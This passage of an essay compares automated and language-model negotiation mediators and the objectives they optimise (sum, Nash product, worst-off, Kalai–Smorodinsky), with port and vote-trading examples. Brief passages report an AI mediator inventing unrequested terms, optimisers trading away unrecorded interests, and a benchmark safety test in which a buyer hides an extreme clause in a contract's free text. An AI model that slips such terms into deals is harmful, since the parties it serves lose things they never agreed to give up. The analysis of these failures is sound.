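A person who took a minute over each of 2,500 proposals would need nearly 42 hours. In practice, a program with a model of the party would have to vote for it, and the party might not see the clauses until the contract was finished. Neither of the 2003 articles describes a final vote on the whole contract, and the mediator stops after the last proposal.

In *Nonlinear negotiation approaches for complex-network optimization*, Marsa-Maestre, Gimenez-Guzman and colleagues (2019) used the earlier protocol, with annealing in the agents, to assign radio channels to the Wi-Fi access points of two internet providers. Each access point can use one of eleven partly overlapping channels. The mediator assigns all the channels at random and then changes one access point at a time. When time runs out, the last assignment that both agents accepted becomes the agreement. A provider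 can end up with a slower connection at one access point in return for faster ones elsewhere, without having offered that trade. In the most complex networks, two annealing agents outperformed a central optimiser and took about a tenth of the time.

Hardly anyone would object to an emergent concession of this kind, because the provider cares about the total performance of its network, which its model measures directly, and has no attachment to channel 6. The mill's managers, however, may well have views about a closure, and no score captures those views.

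A more cautious mediator works only with what the parties submit. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) reviews a design in which each agent first searches its own preferences for contracts that rank highly and submits them as bids. The mediator then looks for contracts common to the bids and chooses among them by total value. A term can therefore enter the package only if both sides have submitted bids that allow it. But the mediator will miss a good package that lies outside the bids, which is where an inventive mediator would be most useful.

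### Searching a graph of issues

A mediator that proposes random changes wastes most of its proposals. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, exploit the fact that most issues interact with only a few others. In a *utility graph*, each issue is a point, and a line joins two issues if the value of one depends on the other. The mediator merges the parties' graphs and looks for a small *cut-set*, a group of issues whose removal splits the rest into separate clusters. For every combination of options in the cut-set, it finds the best options for each cluster separately, since the clusters no longer affect one another. It then compares the totals.

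If one of eight yes-or-no issues connects a cluster of four with a cluster of three, checking every package takes 2^8 = 256 evaluations, while using the graph takes 2 × (2^4 + 2^3) = 48. For two clusters of ten and one connecting issue, the graph reduces the number from 2,097,152 to 4,096. The saving depends on the shape of the graph. In tests with fifty issues and fifty links, the mediator needed about 61,000 queries when a few issues had most of the links, and about 807,000 when the links were random. It needed four to five and a half times as many queries when it used comparison queries instead of value queries. Real parties could not answer even 61,000 queries by hand, so a program would again have to answer for them, using a model of their preferences.

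Unlike annealing, this method is certain to find the highest sum of the parties' values if the graph and the values in it are right. Maximising that sum is only one possible objective.

One of Robu and Klein's examples shows how an item that nobody would request can be part of an optimal package. A seller offers four items, each of which costs the seller 2. The buyer values item 1 at 7 and item 2 at 5, but loses 5 if it gets both, because they partly duplicate each other. Items 3 and 4 are worth nothing to the buyer by themselves, but each adds 4 in combination with the others. (The printed formula repeats a term, apparently by mistake, and these figures use the natural correction.) Items 2, 3 and 4 together are worth 13 to the buyer and cost the seller 6. Their joint gain is 7, and no package has a larger one. The buyer therefore receives two items it would never have bought singly, and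 does not receive item 1, which it valued most.

But the package of all four items also has a joint gain of 7, since it is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 8. The program may choose between the two packages only by the order in which it checks them, and that choice decides whether the buyer gets its favourite item. In this model the deal includes a price, which can compensate the side that the choice leaves worse off. Without a payment, the tie-break would determine who concedes.

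In this design, the parties report values, and the mediator includes a clause whenever it belongs to the combination with the highest total. The parties never vote against a clause, so there are no overrides to count, but the mediator can trace each clause to its source. Item 3, for example, is in the package because of a link to another item, and the buyer can say whether that link is real. With comparison queries, the mediator learns only the order of the parties' preferences and ends up with a set of efficient packages, from which somebody still has to choose one.

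### Proposals from a language model

A language model can skip most of these steps. It reads what the parties have written and drafts a proposal, without necessarily calculating what the proposal is worth to anyone. Its objective may be only an instruction. In an experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two model-driven agents traded resources, and a third instance of the same model mediated with instructions to maximise their total gains. The mediator had to base its proposal on what it knew at that moment. It came close to the maximum when it had complete information about how the agents valued the resources, but when its information was limited or coarse, the agents did better by talking to each other because they could learn during the exchange.

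In Hale and Gratch's experiment, an AI mediates a dispute over a basketball jersey that the buyer says is the wrong one. After every message, a small model rates from one to ten whether the mediator should step in, and if the rating is above seven, a larger model writes an intervention. The mediator can see the conversation and the points each side has assigned to the refund, the two hostile reviews and the apologies. Its instructions list reasons to intervene, such as deadlock or unreasonable demands, and tell it to stay neutral and seek a voluntary agreement. They include no procedure for scoring a proposal against the points.

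One of its messages offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would remove or update the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay for the return shipping, and both sides would post neutral updates. The experiment had only three options for the refund (none, partial or full) and no option for store credit or shipping. The published extract doesn't show whether either party had brought these up earlier in the conversation. If neither had, the model invented them. Neither Klein's mediator nor a graph search can do that, because they only recombine options that somebody has already listed.

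The parties' points assign no value to such an invention. The scoring rule for final deals gives any partial refund half the value of a full one, so a 20% store credit would score the same as half the money back if the parties recorded it as a partial refund. The buyer could be giving up a lot without it showing in the score.

A model's prompt largely determines whether it suggests terms, so a designer can change this by editing a paragraph. The prompts in *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI mediators in group negotiations, describe both a facilitative mediator that proposes no solutions and one that generates options and pushes for compromise.

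In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) based their simulations on 330 real civil disputes from China, with language models playing the mediator and two to six parties. The parties state their claims, and the mediator then drafts a preliminary solution from the facts of the case. The parties discuss it, object and suggest alternatives. When they agree, reach a deadlock or run out of rounds, the mediator writes a final solution, and each party answers "accept", "uncertain" or "reject". The mediation succeeds only if all of them accept.

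A term that no party chose can enter with the preliminary draft, in which case the parties can still notice it during the discussion. It can also enter when the mediator writes the final version, and then the parties can only remove it by rejecting the entire solution. The 2003 protocol has no final vote, so it lacks even that remedy. Another model grades the outcome, for instance on how far the parties converged and how likely they are to go to court, but only after the mediation is over, which is too late to keep a bad term out.

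Software could check a model's draft against a fixed form before the parties see it, but the check would cover only the fields in the form. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a study of AI agents that buy and sell, includes a safety test in which a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition to the contract's free text, such as a unilateral right to refunds for a century. The form had a field for the price but no way to enforce any rule against the added condition.

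## What do these systems optimise, and who gives way under each measure?

Even in small cases, which package is best depends on which of the common objectives is used. In an invented dispute, a city wants to expand its port, a shipping company would use it, and residents live beside it. The three must agree on how late the port may work at night, whether to build an access road past the houses, and whether the city runs the new terminal. Each party's favourite options on these issues add up to 100 points.

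| Issue | Option | City | Company | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night work | All night | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| | Until midnight | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| | None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Access road | Build | 35 | 45 | 0 |
| | Do not build | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| City-run terminal | Yes | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| | No | 0 | 35 | 0 |

All twelve packages are Pareto-efficient, so efficiency alone can't narrow the choice. The next table shows the three in which the parties build the road and the city runs the terminal. These include the winners under the sum, the product and the worst-off measure.

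| Night work | City | Company | Residents | Sum | Product | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All night | 100 | 65 | 15 | **180** | 97,500 | 15 |
| Until midnight | 82 | 57 | 40 | 179 | **186,960** | 40 |
| None | 75 | 45 | 55 | 175 | 185,625 | **45** |

### The sum, the product and the worst-off party

Let U_i(x) be the value of package x to party i, which here is the total of its points. The simplest objective is the sum:

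W(x) = Σ_i U_i(x)

Maximising the sum of the parties' points selects all-night work, by one point. Compared with stopping at midnight, the city gains 18 points and the company 8, while the residents lose 25. Each party's ideal package is worth 100 points, so its total concession is 100 minus what it gets, and maximising the sum of points is the same as minimising the sum of concessions. Under all-night work, concessions total 120 points, of which the residents bear 85, the company 35 and the city none.

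The *Nash product*, from John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining, multiplies the parties' gains over their reservation values d_i:

N(x) = Π_i (U_i(x) − d_i)

With every reservation value at zero, a program that maximises the product of the parties' values picks midnight. The product depends on proportional changes, and moving from all night to midnight reduces the city's value by 18% and the company's by 12% but more than doubles the residents', from 15 to 40. The city and the company would rather work all night, and the residents want no night work at all. If no party had offered or authorised midnight before the program proposed it, all three would be making an emergent concession on that issue: 18 points for the city, 8 for the company and 15 for the residents.

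A third objective looks only at the party that does worst:

M(x) = min_i U_i(x)

This measure selects the option with no night work, because the lowest value is then 45. The company now has the lowest value, having given up 20 points on night work and 35 on the terminal.

Under all three objectives, the road gets built, the residents lose 45 points as a result, and the city gets the terminal. A resident who cares mainly about the road would gain nothing by arguing for a fairer objective among the three.

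### What reservation values change

Suppose that every party has a reservation value of 30 and the program rejects any package that gives a party less. Three of the twelve packages remain: the midnight package, the one without night work, and one with the road, no night work and a company-run terminal, which is worth 35 to the city, 80 to the company and 40 to the residents. The midnight package now has the highest sum, 179 points, because the program rejects all-night work, which would leave the residents with 15.

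Subtracting the reservation value of 30 from each party's score also changes which package has the highest Nash product. The parties' gains over 30 are 52, 27 and 10 at midnight, which multiply to 14,040. Without night work they are 45, 15 and 25, which multiply to 16,875, so no night work wins. Midnight would still win if the program used 30 only as a cut-off. The parties therefore can't tell which package to expect from the statement "We maximise the Nash product" unless the designer also says how reservation values enter the calculation.

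Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. It compares each party's gain with the largest gain that party could hope for. If b_i is the most that party i could get from any package acceptable to everyone, the program maximises the smallest of these fractions:

K(x) = min_i (U_i(x) − d_i) / (b_i − d_i)

In the original theory, the parties can divide things as finely as they like, and each gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. A program that chooses from a finite list can only make the smallest fraction as large as possible. With reservation values of 30, the best acceptable values are 82 for the city, 80 for the company and 55 for the residents. Midnight gives them 100%, 54% and 40% of their largest possible gains, while no night work gives them 87%, 30% and 100%. The rule picks midnight because its smallest fraction is 40%, compared with 30% for no night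 work.

| Measure | Reservation values of 0 | Reservation values of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All night | Until midnight |
| Nash product | Until midnight | None |
| Worst-off party's gain | None | None |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | None | Until midnight |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice depends on a package that it doesn't select. Removing the company-run terminal from the list lowers the most the company could get from 80 to 57 points. The no-night-work package then gives the company 56% of its largest possible gain, so the rule switches to that package and the company loses 12 points.

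Under Nash's axiom of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, deleting an unchosen package must not alter the choice. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this with a monotonicity axiom, under which, roughly, a party should not end up worse off when the possible agreements improve in its favour. Both axioms are attractive, but unchosen packages can affect the outcome under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so a designer who adopts it should expect disputes about which packages belong on the list, including those nobody thinks will win.

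### Comparing one party's points with another's

The sum counts one of the residents' points as equal to one of the city's, but the way the parties assigned their points doesn't justify this. The residents' 40 points for quiet nights mean that night work is two fifths of what they have at stake in the dispute. Their total stake could be much larger or much smaller than the city's.

If the program multiplies the residents' points by just 1.1, the package with the highest sum changes from all night to midnight, and at 1.3 it changes to no night work. The worst-off measure moves the other way, switching from no night work to midnight at 1.3. Midnight then appears to be worth 52 to the residents, which is the lowest value in that package, while the lowest value for no night work is 45. Giving the residents' points more weight makes the residents look better off, so a rule that protects whoever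 looks worst off does less for them.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. They add that a system built on this assumption may encourage people to overstate how much they like or dislike an option.

The Nash product avoids the problem of scale. Multiplying the residents' points and their reservation value by 1.3 multiplies every package's product by 1.3, so the order stays the same. The factor also cancels out of the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions. This is probably the best argument for either rule, but it also means that neither rule can take into account a real difference in what is at stake, such as when losing sleep harms the residents far more than a shorter working day harms the company. This is no loss to someone who thinks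 such comparisons are meaningless, but someone who thinks they are merely difficult may prefer a rough weighting to none.

Scale invariance also does not stop a party from misreporting its reservation value. If the city claims to need 60 points instead of 30, the product of the gains is 5,940 for midnight and 5,625 for no night work. Maximising the product then selects midnight again, and the city gains 7 points from the false claim.

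### Efficient agreements and fair ones

Researchers also score agreements after the fact. One such score is the distance from the Pareto frontier, P:

D(x) = min_{y ∈ P} √( Σ_i (U_i(x) − U_i(y))² )

In the pulp-mill dispute, the efficient package nearest to the even compromise of 50 points each is the trade worth 70 to the department and 80 to the mill, at a distance of 36.1. Another efficient package, worth 85 to the department and 40 to the mill, is almost as near, at 36.4, but would leave the mill worse off than the compromise. A short distance to the frontier is therefore a poor guide to who would lose by moving there.

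The *agreement rate* is simpler still:

A = accepted agreements ÷ negotiations

The settlement rate does not measure the fairness of the agreements. A mediator that settles 95 out of 100 cases gets the same score whether it proposes fair deals or relies on the weaker side to give in.

AgenticPay, the benchmark in *From Chats to Markets*, shows how far these measures can come apart. Five language models bargained as buyers and sellers over goods, taxi rides, meals and flats, in 160 tasks, without a mediator. A contract fixed a price and other terms, such as delivery time or the length of a lease. With V for what the product is worth to the buyer, C for the seller's cost and p for the price, the two values are:

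U_b = V − p + the buyer's value for the other terms

U_s = p − C + the seller's value for the other terms

The price cancels out when the buyer's and seller's gains are added. If a lamp is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $60, and there are no other terms, every price from $60 to $100 produces the same joint gain of $40. If delivery terms were also negotiable, a mediator that maximised only the sum could use it to choose among them, but not to choose a price. Maximising the Nash product would give a price of $80 for the lamp in this example.

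The models nearly always reached an agreement, with only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations running out of time, depending on the model. But the agreements captured, on average, only 57 to 67% of the largest possible joint gain. The researchers counted a deal as efficient if it came within five percentage points of that maximum, and as also fair if the two sides' shares of the maximum had a product of at least 0.20. This fairness test is lenient, since a fully efficient deal can pass with a 72 to 28 split. Even so, no model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its agreements.

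Claude Sonnet 4.6 was efficient most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but only 8.5% of its deals were both efficient and fair, so most of its efficient deals were lopsided. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. Claude was therefore efficient more often than GPT-5.4, but it was only slightly more likely to reach a deal that was also fair. The proprietary models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better, but there is no obvious reason for the gap between the two measures to close by itself.

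High agreement rates also seem to include some deals that were worse than no deal. InternVL3-38B's agreements averaged 57% of the possible joint gain, but its average over all tasks was 29%, counting failed negotiations and contracts that left a side worse off than walking away as zero. Its 8.2% timeout rate would only have lowered the average from 57% to about 52%. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from contracts that one side should have refused.

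The benchmark's main score combines several objectives. For a valid deal in round t, with r_b and r_s as the buyer's and seller's shares of the maximum joint gain, it is:

0.99^(t−1) × (10 + 80 × 4·r_b·r_s + 10)

The two tens in the score reward reaching a deal and reaching it quickly. A first-round deal that gives one side nothing beyond its reservation value has a product of zero but still scores 20, while a failed negotiation scores about −2.6. The researchers used this score only to evaluate the models, not to train them. A developer who trained an agent on it would reward accepting a deal over walking away, even for a side that gained nothing from the deal.

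The choice of score also affects the ranking of the models. GPT-5.4 beat Claude by 35.6 to 34.8 on the combined score, largely because it timed out less often, but Claude was slightly ahead on the sum, the product and the worse-off side's share. These differences are small, and rerunning the tasks moved the combined scores by about a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first on all four measures, but Claude passed it on the product, by 0.071 to 0.068, when the researchers rescored the same contracts with diminishing returns on the non-price terms.

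### Approval as an objective

Some mediators don't score issues at all and try to write something that people will endorse. If ŝ_i(x) is a model's estimate of how strongly person i would agree with text x, the average *predicted approval* in a group of n people is:

S(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ŝ_i(x)

The best-known case is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A 2022 predecessor used formulas like the one above, ranging from the group average to the approval of the most dissenting member. The Habermas Machine replaced ratings with rankings, which avoids comparing one person's enthusiasm with another's.

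Each member of a group of about five writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then picks a winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on majority comparisons between pairs. It does this four times, and the members rank the four winners themselves. They then criticise the top statement, and the system produces a revised set.

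The members see only four of 64 drafts in each round, so they can't vote for a statement that was left out because the second model wrongly predicted they would dislike it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related point that the system infers preferences instead of eliciting them directly. Tessler and colleagues suggested one remedy in 2026, which is to show participants the predictions about them and let them correct the errors.

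The system did well by its own standard, with participants preferring its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. These mediators were trained participants rather than professionals. They were offered a bonus for winning and had no round of critiques. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants rated longer statements higher. However, its lead in endorsement remained after an adjustment for length.

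It is harder to say who gave way, because a statement of opinion commits nobody to act. Tessler and colleagues measured how much each side's opinions influenced the text. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revised ones, so revising the drafts in response to critiques moved the text towards the minority. Participants themselves moved more often towards the majority. Support for the majority's position grew in 29 to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and support for the minority's grew in 20 to 26%. In a third of rounds, participants said that their own original opinion still expressed their view best.

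An average weight of 0.36 doesn't protect any particular minority. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. If the three parties at the port vote on the three packages in the table, all-night work wins because the city and the company both rank it first, and the residents get their last choice.

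Chooi and colleagues propose a test called the *proportional veto core*. A group can block a proposal if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and smaller groups need a larger share. A third of the voters can block a proposal if they prefer more than two thirds of the alternatives. The residents are a third of the voters, and they prefer ten of the twelve port packages to the one that combines all-night work with the road and a city-run terminal, so they can block it. The packages with midnight work and with no night work both pass the test. But if the mediator lists only the three packages in the table, the residents lose their veto, because they prefer exactly two thirds of them to all-night work. Chooi and colleagues accept that the distribution of alternatives must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

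Each test election had 100 simulated voters, each played by a language model. The measure of failure is roughly the fraction of voters one would have to ignore in each group before no group could block the winner. On abortion, it averaged 0.0108 for the Schulze method, 0.0008 for a rule designed to respect the veto, and 0.0609 for a statement picked at random. The Schulze method was clearly worse than the veto rule, but it failed by only about 1% of voters on average, so the case against it rests mainly on what it permits in an unlucky group.

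When all the simulated voters were conservatives, a language model given only the topic of abortion wrote statements with a failure of 0.2775, worse than picking at random from the voters' own statements (0.1751). Adding descriptions of the voters reduced the model's failure to 0.1065, compared with 0.0013 for the veto rule. Simulated conservatives may not vote like real ones, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, what a model drafts as common ground evidently depends on its assumptions about who the voters are.

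Others question whether a mediator should aim at agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. The 2024 paper answered that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a settled disagreement. That is a reasonable defence of a summary, but it would be less convincing for a contract, which has to settle whether the port works after midnight.

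Later proposals extend the method to more people and require less of each. Tessler and colleagues sketch a process for 1,000 residents in which 100 tables of ten each find a common statement, clusters of ten tables combine theirs, and a final round combines the clusters' statements. Participants could inspect the text at every level, but a minority spread evenly across the tables might lose influence at each level. *Habermolt* (2026) criticises the method for still requiring participants to read, write and return as the discussion evolves, and delegates these tasks to AI representatives. Predicted approval would then determine the first screening and replace the human vote.

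### Concessions that cost nothing in the score

Each of these measures depends on what somebody chose to record. Suppose the company wants the residents to waive compensation for noise. The company would gain one point from the waiver and the residents would lose 20, but no one asked the residents about it, so their model gives it a value of zero.

The waiver now raises the score under every objective in the port table. The sum for all-night work rises from 180 to 181, and the product for the midnight package rises from 186,960 to 190,240. The lowest recorded value without night work rises from 45 to 46, because the company's value was the lowest. The program still records the midnight package as worth 40 points to the residents, but it is really worth 20, less than the 30 they need. The optimiser has given up 20 of the residents' points to gain one for the company, while its score for the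 package has risen.

Giving the residents more weight wouldn't help, because their omitted loss counts as zero at any weight. The worst-off measure doesn't help either, because it can protect a party only from losses that it records. A mediator that searches better is more likely to find and trade away an omitted interest that is even slightly useful to someone else.

Optimising predicted approval can cause the same kind of loss through vague wording. All three parties at the port might endorse a promise of "reasonable working hours", but the residents would have lost what they most needed, a fixed time when the noise stops. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements, although they found the statements informative in small groups.

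An agent that reads the full text can sometimes catch terms that the score omits. In AgenticPay's safety test with the scripted buyer, sellers run by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct consistently identified the extreme condition in the free text and refused it. The recorded terms were excellent for the seller, so an optimiser using only those terms would have accepted the deal.

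## Why do packages contain terms that no party chose?

The noise waiver got into the port package because the company gained one point from it and the program had recorded no loss for the residents. Unchosen terms can also come from gaps in the program's model, the rule that combines the parties' wishes, the parties themselves, or the language model that drafts the text.

### Issues that nobody valued

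Suppose the port dispute has a fourth issue, whether lorries drive past the school or through the industrial estate, and all three parties leave it blank. A program that treats a blank as zero now has 24 packages instead of 12, in pairs with identical scores. The midnight package is worth 82 points to the city, 57 to the company and 40 to the residents with either route. No objective can separate the two versions, so the program picks the first in its list or chooses one at random.

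If the school route actually lowers the residents' value by 30 points, they end up with 10 instead of 40, which is below the 30 they need. A random tie-break produces this result half the time, while a fixed order produces it always or never, depending on how somebody typed in the options. Five blank yes-or-no issues give every package 32 tied versions, and if one option on each issue hurts somebody, only one of the 32 hurts nobody.

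A tie requires everybody to be indifferent. If the company enters one point for the school route because it would save a few minutes, the tie disappears and a program that maximises the sum picks that route every time. An issue that only one party has filled in, as with the noise waiver, can therefore be more dangerous than one that everybody left blank.

Wrong weights do the same damage in smaller amounts. Say that a term gives the other parties g points and costs one party L points, but the program has recorded the loss as only ℓ. If the program maximises the sum, it includes the term whenever g is larger than ℓ, although the term lowers the real total unless g is also larger than L. So it makes a bad trade whenever

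ℓ < g < L

For the waiver, ℓ was 0, g was 1 and L was 20. If the residents had recorded 15 of their 20 points, the program could have gone wrong only for gains between 15 and 20. When a weight is too high, the party keeps something it would gladly have traded away.

The program can avoid the blank-issue problem by treating a blank as unknown. It can then ask again, or leave the issue out of the package for the parties to settle themselves. Some parties leave a blank because they don't care, so the form needs a separate answer for "either is fine". These steps don't help when a party has an interest that the form doesn't cover.

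### Terms that harm only together

A program that scores each issue separately and adds up the scores can get a package's value wrong, even when the parties fill in every answer honestly. Suppose the residents have two ways into town, a footbridge and a bus. Losing either would lower their score by 5 points, because they could use the other, but losing both would cut them off and lower it by 60. If the mediator asks about each closure separately, they truthfully answer 5 and 5, and the program records a loss of 10 for a package that closes both, instead of 60.

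Robu and Klein observe that most models in automated negotiation add up the values of separate issues this way. A model with values for pairs of terms as well as single terms, like the one in Klein and colleagues' experiment, would record −5 for each closure and an extra −50 for the two together.

Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* calls preferences *separable* if a voter who prefers one position on a bill to another does so however the other bills turn out. The residents pass this test, since they would rather keep the footbridge whether or not the bus runs. The test isn't enough, though, because how much they would lose without the footbridge depends on whether the bus runs, and an optimiser uses the size of that loss to decide what to trade.

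Asking about every combination is hardly practical. A hundred yes-or-no issues form 4,950 pairs (Robu and Klein's upper figure of 10,000 counts each pair about twice), and at ten seconds a pair the questions would take nearly 14 hours. Asking about pairs might not be enough either. If the residents had a third way into town, they could lose any two and still get there, so only a question about all three would reveal the problem, and a hundred issues form 161,700 groups of three.

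A utility graph reduces the work by including only the links that matter, but someone has to know which ones do. The residents would probably spot the problem at once if they saw both closures in the same draft. If they see only a form and nobody adds the link, its weight is zero and the program treats it like a blank issue.

### Majorities for a package that nobody wanted

Sometimes the program has every party's wishes right and the unchosen package comes from the way it combines them. Three parties vote on three proposals:

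| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Residents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

When three voters decide three proposals separately, each proposal can pass by two votes to one even if no voter wanted all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show in *The paradox of multiple elections* that the winning combination can be the one with the fewest supporters.

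How bad this is depends on what the parties have at stake. If every issue is worth one point to every party, the package of three yeses gives each of them two points out of three. Its total of six is the highest possible, compared with five for any package that a party actually asked for. But suppose each party's "no" is worth ten points to it and each "yes" only one. Three yeses then give each party 2 points out of 12, while three noes would give each of them 10. Issue-by-issue voting still produces three yeses, because it counts votes and ignores stakes. An optimiser given the correct point values would choose three noes, which no party asked for either but which all three would prefer to three yeses.

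A respectable defence of voting issue by issue rests on a result that Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, trace to the economist R. E. Park. If preferences are separable, the only package that could beat every other in head-to-head majority votes is the one that wins issue by issue. But such an unbeatable package may not exist. It doesn't in the ten-point example, where everyone prefers three noes to the three yeses that win issue by issue.

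Something similar happened in November 1990, when California voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that no voter had chosen the combination that won there. They note that this is unsurprising with 268 million possible combinations. Their figures for three environmental bond issues are more informative. The county approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, making it the fifth most popular of eight. About 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% for none.

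With yes-or-no votes, the full paradox needs at least three issues, and support has to be spread fairly evenly over combinations that almost match the winning one. If voters can abstain, two issues are enough. In one of Brams and colleagues' examples, two proposals each pass by six votes to five, although none of the fifteen voters supported both. Parties that leave parts of a form blank therefore make this problem more likely.

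When the issues are logically connected, the result can even contradict itself. Suppose a three-member panel must decide whether the pulp mill's discharge exceeded the limit, whether the mill caused the damage downstream, and whether it owes compensation. All three members agree that it owes compensation if and only if both other answers are yes. The first member says yes to both. The second thinks the discharge exceeded the limit but something else caused the damage. The third thinks the mill caused the damage but stayed within the limit. If the panel decides each question by majority vote, it finds that the mill exceeded the limit, caused the damage, and owes nothing.

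This problem is called the "discursive dilemma". In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) prove that no systematic procedure can solve every problem of this type. The panel can vote on the two findings and deduce the rest, but then the mill pays although two of the three members think it owes nothing. Or it can vote only on compensation, which leaves the agreement without reasons. A mediator can at least check a draft for contradictions and put the package to a vote as a whole. The check will show that something must change, but not which finding.

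### Trades that hurt the people outside them

Votes ignore how much each party has at stake. Trading can remedy this by letting a party give up a vote on something minor for a vote on something it cares about, but it can also go wrong, as Riker and Brams (1973) show in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. In their example, as set out by Casella and Macé, three voters, here called Ada, Ben and Cleo, decide six proposals by majority. The table shows what each proposal is worth to each voter if it passes. A proposal that fails is worth nothing to anyone.

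| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleo | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter gets 2 points. But Ben hates proposal 2 and Cleo hates proposal 1. Ben gives Cleo his vote on proposal 1 in return for hers on proposal 2, and both proposals fail. Ada and Ben then do the same with proposals 3 and 4, and Ada and Cleo with 5 and 6.

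| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After Ben and Cleo trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After Ada and Ben trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After Ada and Cleo trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, the two voters who make it gain 2 points each and the third voter loses 6. Every voter makes two trades and is left out of one, so each gains 4 points, loses 6 and ends up 2 points worse off. No voter made a mistake in any single trade, yet all six proposals failed, which nobody wanted.

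The example depends on people trading in pairs. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) proves that if coalitions of any size can trade, trading can always reach a stable point, and every stable outcome is Pareto-efficient. When Ada, Ben and Cleo have zero points each, all three could agree to undo their trades. That would restore the original position, in which Ben and Cleo have the same reason to trade as before, so the same trades may repeat.

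An efficient outcome can also leave one party worse off. Casella and Macé note that if Ben and Cleo follow their first trade with another, on proposals 3 and 6, trading stops. Only proposals 4 and 5 then pass, which gives Ben and Cleo 5 points each and Ada −8. No coalition can improve on this for all its members, so the outcome is stable and efficient, although Ada is 10 points worse off than before anyone traded.

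A mediator that maximises the sum for all three voters would avoid these trades, because each of the six proposals is worth a total of +1 and should pass. The danger arises when software brokers one bilateral deal after another, or when a majority can adopt the result over the objections of anyone left out of the deal. Giving every party a veto on the final package would protect Ada, provided that rejecting the package cancels the trades.

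How often do such trades do harm? Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, studies a committee whose members don't know one another's preferences. A member who would give up a vote on issue 2 for another vote on issue 1 expects to gain

E = 2|u₁| · P(A) · P(C|A) − 2|u₂| · P(B) · P(D|B)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two issues are worth to this member. A and B are the events that the trading partner disagrees on issue 1 and on issue 2, and C and D are the events that the traded vote decides the result. The factor of 2 is there because an issue is worth +u if it goes one way and −u if it goes the other. The formula leaves out the other members' stakes. Jones finds that trades typically lower the group's total because they override the majority, but that the probability of a trade helping the group can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how preferences are distributed.

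The voters in his model are short-sighted and badly informed, but a mediator that knows everyone's confidential preferences need not be either. Riker and Brams think that occasional trading is probably beneficial and that systematic trading causes the paradox. Software that makes trades easy and quick seems likely to push a group towards systematic trading.

### Deals that cannot be undone

Order matters more when each partial deal is binding. Suppose the city and the company first sign a contract to build the road and run the port all night. Only two of the twelve port packages remain, and they differ only in who runs the terminal. The residents get 15 points if the city runs it and nothing if the company does. Both packages fall short of the 30 they need, so either agreement is worse for them than none, even though nine of the original twelve packages gave them at least 40.

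*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for negotiations of this kind. Each player has a list of possible commitments, which all start at 0. Two players at a time can agree to change some of theirs to 1, and nobody can change a 1 back. The commitments contribute to goals that different players like or dislike. Some goals count in proportion to the commitments made, while others count only once all the required commitments are in place. The players receive their payoffs only at the end.

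A player who receives an offer halfway through therefore has to guess what it will eventually be worth. The researchers compared three ways of guessing. A *myopic* player counts only what the commitments would be worth if the game stopped now. A *cautious* player assumes everything it likes will happen anyway, so a new deal can only add harm. A *threat-minded* player assumes others will bring about some of the outcomes it dislikes whatever it does, so it accepts harm more readily in return for progress. The table shows how much negotiating changed the players' combined payoff, compared with each of them acting alone.

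| | Mostly harmful goals, with traps | Mostly beneficial goals | Climate exercise |
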